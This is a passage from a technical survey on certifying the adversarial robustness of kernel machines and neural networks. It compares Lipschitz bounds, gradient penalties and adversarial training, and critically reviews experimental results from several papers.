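Proposition 2.1 combines these limits to bound each pair's contribution from above, adds up the bounds and takes the square root. The printed formula lacks the square root, but the derivation requires it. The result is a valid bound because a sum cannot exceed the sum of its terms' maxima, but it is loose because different pairs reach their maxima at different points. Even within one pair, the dot product grows with the distance from the midpoint while the similarities shrink, so they cannot all be largest at the same point.

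In the example, x = 1 and R = 0.62, so the ball runs from 0.38 to 1.62. h is steepest at 0.38.

| Pair of training points | Limit used in the bound | Actual value at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| −1 with itself | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| 1 with −1, both orders | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sum | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| Slope (square root of the sum) | 1.40 | 1.04 |

Most of the excess comes from the pair of −1 with itself. The bound multiplies the squared distance from −1 to the right end of the ball by the squared similarity at the left end. The resulting slope of 1.40 certifies a radius of 0.62, slightly less than the RKHS norm does. At x = 3, where the score is only 0.135, the order reverses:

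| Basis of the certificate | Radius at x = 1 | Radius at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Exact global constant | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pairwise local bound | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Exact local constant | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| True distance | 1 | 3 |

Far from the training points the bumps fade, so the score and its slope approach zero. The smaller slope tightens only the local bounds. At x = 3, all four certificates cover only a small part of the true distance.

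The pairwise bound also takes a lot of computation. MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, and the sum over them has to be repeated for every test image and every trial value of R. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore evaluated the bound only for their best parameter settings. They describe the term-by-term approach as "quite pessimistic" and expect that better bounds exist.

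### Which kernels have a finite constant

The certificate based on the RKHS norm needs the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, which is infinite for some kernels. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) determines when it is finite for continuous shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference x − y. Such a kernel is, up to a constant factor, an average of waves cos(w·(x − y)) over random frequencies w, whose distribution depends on the kernel. High frequencies make the feature map change quickly as its input changes.

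Reverdi and colleagues prove that the feature map is Lipschitz if and only if this distribution has a finite second moment (the average of ‖w‖²). The squared Lipschitz constant is then k(x, x) times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the components of the frequency w. Equivalently, the squared constant measures how sharply the kernel curves downwards at its peak. Earlier work had shown that a finite second moment is sufficient. Reverdi and colleagues show that it is also necessary and that the constant is exact.

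| Kernel (t is the distance between the inputs) | Lipschitz constant of the feature map |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−γt²) | √(2γ) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν > 1 and unit length scale | √(ν/(ν − 1)) |
| Matérn with ν ≤ 1 | infinite |
| Laplace, exp(−t), the Matérn case ν = 1/2 | infinite |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network with random hidden weights of standard deviation s | s/√2 |

The last kernel is not shift-invariant. It describes a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many neurons, where training adjusts only the output weights. The usual method of multiplying one constant per layer gives s, which is 41% too large.

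The Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz because the kernel has a sharp point at its peak. For inputs a distance t apart, the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2e^(−t), which is about 2t when t is small, so the kernel distance is about √(2t). Two inputs 0.01 apart have features 0.14 apart, a ratio of 14. At a distance of 0.0001 the ratio is 141, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Fiedler proves more generally that if a kernel is Lipschitz, the functions in its RKHS are guaranteed only to satisfy a bound in terms of the square root of the distance between inputs.

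Any particular Laplace kernel machine has a finite Lipschitz constant. Each bump exp(−‖x − x_r‖) has a slope of at most 1, so the sum of the absolute weights is a valid Lipschitz bound for the score. But no single bound holds for all functions with the same RKHS norm. For example, if a positive and a negative Laplace bump are 0.02 apart, the slope between the peaks is about 2, but the bumps nearly cancel, so the RKHS norm is only 0.2. Scaling this function up to norm 1 gives a slope of about 10, and moving the peaks closer together while keeping the norm at 1 makes the slope arbitrarily large. A penalty on the RKHS norm therefore doesn't cap the slope of a Laplace machine as it does for a Gaussian one.

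Replacing the Gaussian bumps in the earlier example with Laplace bumps leaves the score at x = 1 and the RKHS norm unchanged. The kernel distance certifies a radius of 0.24, and the sum of absolute weights, 2, certifies 0.43. The exact global Lipschitz constant, 1 + e^(−2) ≈ 1.14, is slightly smaller than in the Gaussian case and certifies 0.76. An infinite feature-map constant is therefore no evidence that a trained Laplace machine is fragile.

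For large datasets, engineers often approximate a kernel by a finite number N of random features, such as cosine waves with random frequencies. Certifying the boundary distance then requires the Lipschitz constant of this finite feature map. For a Gaussian, a Matérn and a ReLU kernel, Reverdi and colleagues drew 3,000 random maps for each value of N and estimated the maps' Lipschitz constants on inputs between −1 and 1. The gap between the 90th percentile of these estimates and the exact constant shrank towards zero as N grew, though they leave open whether this always happens.

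### Training to a prescribed constant

The same inequality lets engineers choose a Lipschitz constant before training. *Training Lipschitz continuous operators using reproducing kernels* (van Waarde and Sepulchre, 2021) calls a kernel *nonexpansive* if the kernel distance between two inputs never exceeds their ordinary distance. Every function in the RKHS of such a kernel has its RKHS norm as a Lipschitz constant. The Gaussian kernel is nonexpansive when γ is at most 1/2. The Laplace kernel isn't, but multiplying it by 1 + t smooths its peak and makes it nonexpansive.

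Van Waarde and Sepulchre fit the function by regularised least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖f‖². Let G be the matrix of similarities between training points, y the list of target values and I the identity matrix. The solution has weights (G + λI)^(−1) y, and its RKHS norm is the length of G^(1/2)(G + λI)^(−1) y. A large enough λ brings this norm below any positive limit. They recommend a λ just large enough to meet the limit, because a larger one fits the data less well. *Kernel-based models for system analysis* (2021) contains this recommendation and the proofs.

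Training only requires solving a system of linear equations. Van Waarde and Sepulchre contrast this with methods for Lipschitz-bounded neural networks that rely on semidefinite programming, a much more computationally demanding kind of optimisation. They applied their method to modelling the potassium current in a nerve cell, choosing λ so that the norm was 0.9903, just below the limit of 1. They did not test classifiers, and they say more studies are needed to compare the two approaches.

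Shrinking the constant does not necessarily move the boundary, just as with a linear score. Suppose the training set consists of the points 1 and −1 with targets 1 and −1, and γ is again 0.5. The solution is h(x)/(0.865 + λ), where h is the score from the example. Raising λ from 0 to 0.45 lowers the RKHS norm from 1.52 to 1, but the score at x = 1 also falls, from 1 to 0.66. The certified radius stays at 0.66 because λ only rescales the score. With more training points, λ also changes the shape of the function and can move the boundary.

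### Lipschitz penalties and shifted data

The Lipschitz constant of the loss has a second interpretation, as the price of uncertainty about the data. Suppose an opponent may move the training inputs, as long as the average distance moved is at most r. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove that

worst average loss ≤ original average loss + r × (Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input).

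This opponent is stronger than the one in adversarial training, which can move each input by at most r. With r = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, the stronger opponent can move the inputs by a total of 100, so it can move ten inputs by 10 each and leave the other 990 unchanged. The right-hand side is therefore also an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and training with a Lipschitz penalty lowers this bound.

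The two sides are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input, as it is for a linear score with the usual losses. For other classifiers, Cranko and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides by how far the loss rises above its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. This bound is uninformative for a Gaussian kernel machine on an unbounded input space, because the loss is bounded and its envelope is therefore constant. The gap could then be as large as the whole penalty.

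The penalised loss was close to the loss under attack for 100 random Gaussian kernel classifiers, each built from 100 MNIST images. This suggests that the inequality is fairly tight for such functions.

Applying the penalty requires the Lipschitz constant. Limiting the gradient at randomly chosen inputs is impractical because the number of inputs needed can grow exponentially with the dimension d. Cranko and colleagues instead treat each partial derivative of f as a function in the RKHS. The largest eigenvalue of the d by d matrix of inner products between these derivatives is an upper bound on the squared gradient norm at every input. For a two-class machine, limiting this eigenvalue is a convex constraint on the weights, so training with a convex loss remains a convex problem.

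Cranko and colleagues report that the eigenvalue bound is significantly tighter than the one from the RKHS norm, but it is sometimes looser. With a one-dimensional input, the eigenvalue is the squared RKHS norm of the derivative. In the example with bumps of opposite sign, the eigenvalue gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.68 and a radius of 0.52, while the RKHS norm gives 1.32 and 0.66. If both bumps are positive, the eigenvalue bound is 1.09 and the norm bound is 1.51, while the true Lipschitz constant is about 0.64.

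Their comparison also overstates the advantage. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1/√(2γ), they multiply the RKHS norm by the larger of 1/σ and 1, but the exact factor is 1/σ. They set σ to the median distance between images, which is well above 1 for MNIST because two digits typically differ in dozens of pixels. The norm-based bound in their comparison is therefore σ times larger than necessary.

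The eigenvalue has no simple formula, so Cranko and colleagues estimate it from sampled points using the Nyström method. In general this could again take exponentially many samples, but the Gaussian kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, so the method can treat each coordinate separately. If the estimate is at most L², then with high probability the true eigenvalue is at most L² + ε. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/ε² and only logarithmically with d. The proof assumes that a limited number of the kernel's leading eigenfunctions account for nearly all of each bump and its derivative, and that these eigenfunctions stay bounded. Gaussian and periodic kernels meet both conditions. The experiments used a faster procedure, which repeatedly searches for the input where the function is steepest and adds it to the sample. The theorem does not cover this procedure.

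Cranko and colleagues tested the trained machines on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The Gaussian machine was more accurate under attack than two Parseval networks, whose training keeps the Lipschitz constant of each layer near 1. A machine with the inverse kernel only matched the weaker of the two. To check that the attacks were effective, they allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 8, and the attack then turned each of ten random MNIST digits into every other class.

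These results are not certificates. For Euclidean attacks, the limit of 100 on the Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of about 0.007 at a margin of 1, but the attacks used changes of length 1 to 6. For CIFAR-10, the attacks changed the kernel machine's inputs, which were 512 features that a neural network had extracted from each image. The results are therefore little evidence of robustness to pixel changes, which the network could amplify before they reached the kernel machine.

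## What does a gradient penalty do to a kernel machine?

The method of Cranko and colleagues limits the slope of a kernel machine at every possible input, which takes a lot of computation. Penalising the slope only at the training points is much easier. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed such a penalty together with their theorem on certified radii, and later work derives similar penalties from adversarial training.

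### The cross-Lipschitz regulariser

For n training points and K classes, the *cross-Lipschitz regulariser* is

Ω(f) = 1/(nK²) × Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖²,

where i runs over the training points, l and m run over the classes, and the norm is Euclidean. Training minimises the average loss plus λΩ(f), and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The certificate depends on the largest slope of the lead anywhere in a ball. Ω replaces that maximum with the slope at the centre of the ball and averages over all pairs of classes, so a small Ω does not guarantee a large certified radius.

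The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which for true class y equals log(1 + Σ exp(f_k − f_y)), where the sum is over all other classes k. Both the loss and the penalty Ω depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same function to every score changes neither of them, nor the decision. It can change the RKHS norm, or a penalty on the gradient of each score separately.

The gradients of a kernel machine are linear in its weights, so Ω is a sum of squares of linear functions and is therefore convex. The cross-entropy is also convex in the scores. Any local minimum of the training objective is therefore a global minimum.

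The RKHS norm also penalises slopes, but it penalises higher derivatives as well, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. With a Gaussian kernel, a gradient penalty therefore restricts fine detail much less than the RKHS norm does. This can be seen by treating a score as a mixture of waves. With one input coordinate and γ = 0.5, the squared RKHS norm penalises a wave of frequency 5 about 160,000 times as much as a wave of frequency 1 with the same height. The gradient penalty penalises it 25 times as much if the training points sample the waves evenly.

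### The 2017 experiment

Hein and Andriushchenko trained Gaussian kernel machines on the 60,000 MNIST training images with each penalty and chose the settings with the lowest test error. Their attack treats the scores as linear around the image and computes the smallest change that would reach the decision boundary under that approximation while keeping all pixel values valid. It then uses binary search to find a point on the actual boundary. The certified radii come from the bound over pairs of training points. Both the changes and the radii are measured in the Euclidean norm.

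| Penalty | Test error | Mean size of successful attack | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The test errors under the two penalties differed by only four images out of 10,000. But the attack needed 63% larger changes against the cross-Lipschitz machine than against the machine with the RKHS penalty, even though the cross-Lipschitz machine's certified radius was 22% smaller. The RKHS machine had the largest certified radius of all the machines, yet it was the easiest to attack, including when compared with the machine with no penalty.

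This is probably in part because the pairwise bound is loose and misses most of the cancellation between large weights of opposite sign. The RKHS norm discourages such weights, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty does so only indirectly. The attack sizes are also hard to compare, because an attack that linearises the scores may work less well on one machine than on another. The mean boundary distance of the cross-Lipschitz machine lies between 0.045 and 3.12, a factor of 69, and the ranges for the other two machines overlap with it. The data therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the gradient penalty moved the boundary.

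Hein and Andriushchenko also show what the changed images look like. For one handwritten 1, a change of length 1.2 made the machine with the RKHS penalty predict a 7. The cross-Lipschitz machine needed a change of length 3.5 before it predicted a different digit, an 8, and they judge that the changed image lies between a 1 and an 8. Much larger distances would be undesirable, because the classifier would have to keep its prediction even when the digit itself had changed.

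### Regularised support vector machines as robust ones

The RKHS norm has its own claim to be a robustness penalty, and an older one. A support vector machine minimises a norm of its weights plus the total *hinge loss*. With labels y of 1 or −1, the hinge loss of a point is 1 − y(w·x + b), or zero if that number is negative. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is the same problem as minimising the hinge loss alone against an opponent who moves the training points:

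worst total loss when the sizes of all the moves add up to at most c = total loss + c × (dual norm of w).

The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so moving a point by a distance t adds at most t times the dual norm of w. The distances sum to at most c, so all the moves together add at most c times that norm. The opponent can reach this limit if the classifier gets some point wrong. That point's hinge loss is on its sloping part, so moving it alone by c, in the direction that lowers its score fastest, raises the loss by exactly the limit. If w has dual norm 5 and c is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5.

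The theorem requires training data that no linear classifier can separate without errors, because if a classifier separates the data with a large enough margin, small moves do not increase its loss and the penalty overstates the worst case. The theorem gives the same penalty for other opponents, such as one who may move only a single point, by at most c.

*Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) notes that the equivalence gives the tuning parameter of a support vector machine a new interpretation as the opponent's total budget. The points share this budget, as they do with the opponent of Cranko and colleagues. Xu and colleagues prefer a shared budget to a separate one for each point because they consider it overly conservative to assume that many points suffer their worst disturbance at once. They are mainly concerned with noise and with accuracy on new data, and they use the equivalence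 to prove that support vector machines approach the best achievable accuracy as the amount of data grows.

For a linear score, w is both the weight vector and the gradient, so penalising the norm of the weights also penalises the gradient. With a nonlinear kernel, the weight vector and the gradient with respect to the input are different. The score is still linear in the bump k(x, ·), so the same argument applies, but the opponent now moves the bump instead of the input, and the penalty is the RKHS norm.

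### Training against shifts in feature space

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) train against an adversary that can move the bump of an input x anywhere within a ball of radius δ in the RKHS. The ball contains the bumps of all inputs within kernel distance δ of x, so the worst loss over the ball is an upper bound on the worst loss over those inputs. The ball also contains many points that are not the bump of any input.

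For the Gaussian kernel, a ball of radius δ in feature space covers the inputs within Euclidean distance √(log(2/(2 − δ²))/γ). The paper's table of radii has δ where the definition of the kernel distance gives δ², so its radii are too large when δ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, a feature radius of 0.1 covers an input radius of 0.1, and a feature radius of √2 covers every input. The Laplace kernel exp(−t) needs a much larger feature radius, 0.44, to cover an input radius of 0.1.

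The score h(x) = k(x, 1) − k(x, −1) from the certification example shows how conservative the bound can be. At x = 1 the score is 0.865. A shift of size 0.5 in feature space can lower it by 0.5‖h‖ ≈ 0.66, to 0.21. Inputs within kernel distance 0.5 of x = 1 range from 0.48 to 1.52, and the lowest score among them is 0.54. The bound therefore allows about twice the drop in score that a real change of the input within that distance can cause.

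In return, the worst case has a formula. Ribeiro and colleagues work on regression, where the machine predicts a number y and the loss is the squared error. The worst shift points along f itself, so the worst loss is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

The new objective puts the norm inside the square, whereas ordinary regularised least squares adds the squared norm outside it. The new objective can be minimised by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems, with the weights and the strength of the norm penalty recomputed after each one. Points that the current function fits closely get larger weights, and the penalty strengthens as the average error grows, so it adapts to the noise in the data. Setting δ in proportion to 1/√n provably gives nearly the error rate that ordinary regularised least squares reaches only when its penalty is tuned to the noise level.

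They tested robustness on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. The table gives R², the share of variance the predictions explain. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

| Training method | No attack | Attack, 2-norm 0.1 | Attack, infinity-norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with tuned RKHS penalty | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
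| Feature-space training, δ ∝ 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training on inputs, infinity-norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against shifts in feature space gave much more robustness than training on attacked inputs, even though the test attacks changed the inputs, which is exactly what input-space training is meant to defend against. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space objective is easier to optimise. Input-space training scored almost the same as ordinary least squares, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the search for the worst inputs accomplished little. If so, the experiment compared an exact solution of the feature-space problem with a poor solution of the input-space one. Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification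 to future work.

### From adversarial training to a gradient penalty

Rahul Yadav and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, keep the opponent in input space and approximate the worst case instead. Let ℓ be the loss as a function of a single score f(x), and let the opponent change x by at most ε in the p-norm. For a small change δ of the input,

ℓ(f(x + δ)) ≈ ℓ(f(x)) + ℓ′(f(x)) ∇f(x)·δ.

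By Hölder's inequality, the last term is at most ε |ℓ′(f(x))| times the dual norm of ∇f(x), and the best δ reaches this value. So

worst loss ≈ ℓ(f(x)) + ε |ℓ′(f(x))| × (dual norm of ∇f(x)).

Adversarial training with small changes to the inputs is therefore approximately ordinary training with a gradient penalty whose strength is the attack radius. For infinity-norm attacks, the penalty is the sum of the absolute slopes. It uses a different norm from the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, does not square it, and includes the factor |ℓ′|, which is small for points that the machine classifies with confidence.

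That factor makes the problem non-convex, because it multiplies one function of the weights by another. The *logistic loss*, the cross-entropy for two classes, has |ℓ′| ≤ 1, and Yadav and colleagues replace the factor with 1. The result is convex, but it penalises the slope at a point with score 3 about 21 times as heavily as the linearised loss does.

They describe the method as working through an upper bound on the robust loss. What it bounds is the linearised loss, and the true loss can be higher. For the score h at the training point x = 1, with its correct label, the logistic loss rises as follows:

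| Attack radius ε | True worst rise in loss | Linearised rise | Convex penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The linearised rise is always too small here, because h is flatter at the training point than on the way to the boundary. The convex penalty is large enough at first, but is too small once the attack reaches the boundary at distance 1.

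### The shape of the solution and the training steps

With only a loss and an RKHS norm in the objective, the best function is a weighted sum of bumps at the training points. A gradient penalty changes this. The slope of f at x_i is the inner product of f with the derivative of the bump at x_i, so the objective now depends on those derivatives too. The best function has the form

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i) + Σ_i β_i · ∂k(x, x_i),

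where ∂k is the gradient of the kernel with respect to its second argument, and β_i is a list of d numbers. For a Gaussian kernel, each derivative term is zero at x_i, positive on one side and negative on the other. It tilts the score at x_i without changing its value there. Hein and Andriushchenko used only the bumps, so their machine could not tilt the score at one point independently of its height.

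Tilting can satisfy the penalty without making the classifier more robust. The slope of h is 0.27 at both training points, 1 and −1, and adding derivative terms with β = −0.46 at both points reduces it to zero. The boundary stays at 0 and the slope there is still 1.21, but the score at x = 1 falls from 0.865 to 0.74. The certificate from the exact global constant therefore shrinks from 0.71 to 0.61. This is less of a problem on real datasets, which have more training points, so the penalty constrains the slope in more places.

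In the two-class case with infinity-norm attacks, Yadav and colleagues rewrite ε times the sum of absolute slopes as the largest value of ∇f(x_i)·δ_i over all δ_i with entries between −ε and ε. Training then adjusts α, β and δ together, starting from zero:

1. Draw a random batch of training points and compute the score and its gradient at each.
2. Change each α_i in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability, as in ordinary training.
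3. Subtract a multiple of δ_i from β_i, which reduces the slope in the direction of δ_i.
4. Move δ_i along the gradient of the score, and cut off any entry that leaves the range from −ε to ε.

The steps get smaller over time, and the final machine is a weighted average of the intermediate ones. Training used batches of 128 points and 500 updates. With ε = 0, β stays at zero and the procedure trains an ordinary *kernel logistic regression*, a kernel machine with the logistic loss. The theory requires a kernel with two continuous derivatives, so it covers the Gaussian kernel but not the Laplace kernel, which has a sharp point at its peak.

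The number of coefficients in the general solution grows with the number of classes, reaching 471 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels in ten classes. Yadav and colleagues prove that the linearised problem has an optimal solution with only one tilt direction per training image, shared by all classes, which reduces the number to 48 million. Restricting the solution to this form makes the problem non-convex, even after they bound the factor |ℓ′|. Their algorithm runs without this restriction for one or two passes through the data, then approximately projects the coefficients onto the nearest ones that satisfy it. Training took about 86,000 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 720 seconds for adversarial training of a small convolutional network.

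### Kernel machines and neural networks under attack

Yadav and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether kernel machines are more robust than neural networks without any special training. They trained machines with Gaussian and Laplace kernels using three losses: logistic, squared error and hinge. They compared these with fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. Most tests used three collections of 28 by 28 greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). They tuned the ordinary models for accuracy on unattacked images.

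Two attacks followed the gradient of the loss. *Projected gradient descent* took 100 small steps that raised the loss, returning to the permitted ball whenever a step left it. The other attack came from AutoAttack, a standard collection. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies.

The most striking result is on KMNIST, where Gaussian kernel logistic regression classified 73.4% of the images correctly when every pixel could change by up to 40 of the 255 grey levels. With adversarial training, a LeNet classified 28.0% correctly and a fully connected network 20.1%. The gaps were sometimes larger in two-class problems. For T-shirts against bags in Fashion-MNIST, with changes of up to 20 grey levels, Gaussian kernel logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary fully connected network.

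They also estimated the boundary distance of single images by searching for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. On 423 KMNIST images, the median radius was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the networks with adversarial training. By this measure, the kernel machine with the gradient penalty was the most robust model on all three datasets. On KMNIST it classified 88.4% of the unattacked images correctly.

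### Are kernel machines natively more robust?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks. Their results support this for Fashion-MNIST but are more mixed for KMNIST. The table shows percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent for models without adversarial training.

| Model | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
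|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplace, squared error | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplace, hinge loss | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian, hinge loss | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |

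On KMNIST at an attack radius of 8/255, both networks are more accurate than every kernel machine in the table, the WideResNet by more than eight points. The Laplace machines overtake it only at larger radii. The networks start with higher accuracy but lose it faster as the radius grows, so which model is more robust depends on the radius. Gaussian kernel logistic regression is the most robust ordinary kernel machine overall, but it reached only 87.0% on unattacked Fashion-MNIST images, 6.6 points below the WideResNet.

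The comparison on KMNIST at 40/255 also favours the kernel machine because the networks had trained only against changes of up to 16/255. The Gaussian kernel alone cannot explain the 73.4%, since the Gaussian machine with squared error fell to 12.5% at the same radius. For the Gaussian support vector machine, the paper gives 16.2% in its text but 3.9% in an appendix table. With either figure, the result depends heavily on the loss or on how Yadav and colleagues tuned and trained each machine.

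A gradient-based attack can also fail because the gradients are misleading, which is called gradient masking. To check for this, Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the loss at random nearby points without using the model's gradients. SPSA was weaker than the gradient-based attacks on most models, and they take this as evidence against masking. The exceptions were machines that approximate the Laplace kernel by random features. The table shows one with 50,000 features on KMNIST.

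| Attack radius | Accuracy under gradient-based attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

At 20/255 this model does worse than guessing among ten classes, though the gradient-based attack alone would make it look like one of the most robust in the study. Yadav and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to the random frequencies of the Laplace kernel, which come from a distribution with very large outliers. The same property gives the exact feature map an infinite Lipschitz constant.

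The false 71.2% is close to the 73.4% for Gaussian kernel logistic regression at the same radius on the same dataset. The published SPSA results for that machine show no masking on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, but they don't cover KMNIST. SPSA is also a limited check, because it compared losses at points within 0.001 per pixel of the current image, about a quarter of a grey level, so it too tests only the immediate surroundings of an image.

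Yadav and colleagues mostly found that kernels with narrower bumps or sharper peaks were more robust to attack. This is hard to reconcile with the Lipschitz bounds, because both properties raise the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. Laplace machines with a smaller length scale, which makes the bumps narrower, generally kept more accuracy against strong attacks, though they were often less accurate without one. The pattern was less clear for Gaussian machines. With the length scale fixed, smoother kernels did worse on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. The bounds may be too loose to rank kernels, or the attacks may be less effective against narrow bumps, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

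Earlier studies disagree about whether Gaussian support vector machines are robust. According to Yadav and colleagues, a 2021 thesis by T. T. Wang found that they are not, while Han and Rubinstein (2017) found that a carefully chosen, less smooth kernel made them much harder to evade by gradient descent. Yadav and colleagues say that proper tuning makes these machines robust. The accuracy of their own tuned version fell from 89.6% to 8.3% on Fashion-MNIST at a perturbation size of 20/255, though LeNet's fell to 0.2%.

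There is little evidence beyond small greyscale images. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the pairs, by up to four points, but LeNet was more robust under infinity-norm attacks. They also tested three tabular datasets, using an attack that keeps the entries plausible. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the neural network was clearly the most robust model. On Phishing, the plain kernel machine was less accurate than the network at the two smaller of three attack radii, and only a variant that learns which features matter did better.

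All these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robustness. Yadav and colleagues offer no certificates, and the certificate based on the RKHS norm could hardly confirm their most striking result, which involves a change of 40/255 in each of 784 pixels, or a Euclidean distance of 4.4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead at any input is at most the RKHS norm of the lead function. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale σ, this keeps the certified radius below 1.18σ, however well the machine is trained. The largest length scale they tried for kernel logistic regression was 4, which gives a limit of 4.7. The certified radius could come near that limit only at an input where the lead function is almost a single Gaussian bump centred on that input.

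## How is the Lipschitz constant of a neural network bounded, and can the number be trusted?

Each layer of a neural network can amplify a change that earlier layers have already amplified, so the usual bound on the network's Lipschitz constant multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. This bound takes little computation, but it can be thousands of times too large. Tighter bounds take much more computation. Some of the numbers in use are estimates rather than bounds, and an estimate below the true constant can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

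### The product of layer norms

A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, the spectral norm ‖W‖. Adding a bias does not change the distance between two outputs, and a ReLU never increases it, so ‖W‖ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole layer in the Euclidean norm. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' norms to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The full matrix of a convolutional layer is very large, but because the layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, they could use a Fourier transform to split the matrix into one small matrix per frequency.

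Their bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet range from 2.75 to 11. None of these is extreme, but their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. A margin of 1 therefore certifies a distance to the decision boundary of only about a millionth.

A network with one input x, two hidden units and one score shows why the product overestimates:

score = ReLU(3x) − 3 ReLU(−x).

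The weights are (3, −1) in the first layer and (1, −3) in the second. Only the first unit is on for positive x and only the second for negative x, and the score is 3x in both cases. The network therefore computes the linear function 3x, so its Lipschitz constant is 3 and the point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary. Each weight vector has Euclidean norm √10, so the product bound is 10.

Part of the excess comes from misalignment between the layers, because the first layer amplifies the input most into the first unit, while the second layer gives more weight to the second unit. Even with both units on, the slope would be only 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 6. The rest arises because no input turns both units on.

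| Basis of the bound | Bound on the slope | Certified radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 10 | 0.3 |
| Worst on/off pattern, reachable or not | 6 | 0.5 |
| Exact constant | 3 | 1 |

### The exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses networks in which every output weight is 1. The gradient is then the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, so finding the Lipschitz constant means choosing the units whose vectors have the longest sum. If the vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so none can be ruled out. Finding the pattern with the longest sum amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to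 be NP-hard.

With 20 hidden units there are about a million patterns. Luo and colleagues cite a later result that even approximating the constant is intractable in general, under a standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both results concern the worst case, and the constant can be easy to compute for a particular network, like the one above.

### A local bound for one hidden layer

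The certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko needs a bound on the slope only within a ball around the input, where many units may be unable to switch. Let u_r be the weight vector of hidden unit r, and let v_r be the difference between the two classes' output weights for that unit. The squared length of the lead's gradient at a point y is

Σ_r Σ_s v_r v_s (u_r·u_s) σ′(u_r·y) σ′(u_s·y),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If y stays within R of the input x, then u_r·y stays within R‖u_r‖ of u_r·x. Hein and Andriushchenko assume that σ′ increases with its argument, as it does for the smooth approximation of the ReLU in their experiments. Each slope is then largest at the upper end of its range and smallest at the lower end. Their Proposition 2.2 uses the largest slopes in the positive terms of the sum and the smallest slopes in the negative ones, and takes the square root of the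 total.

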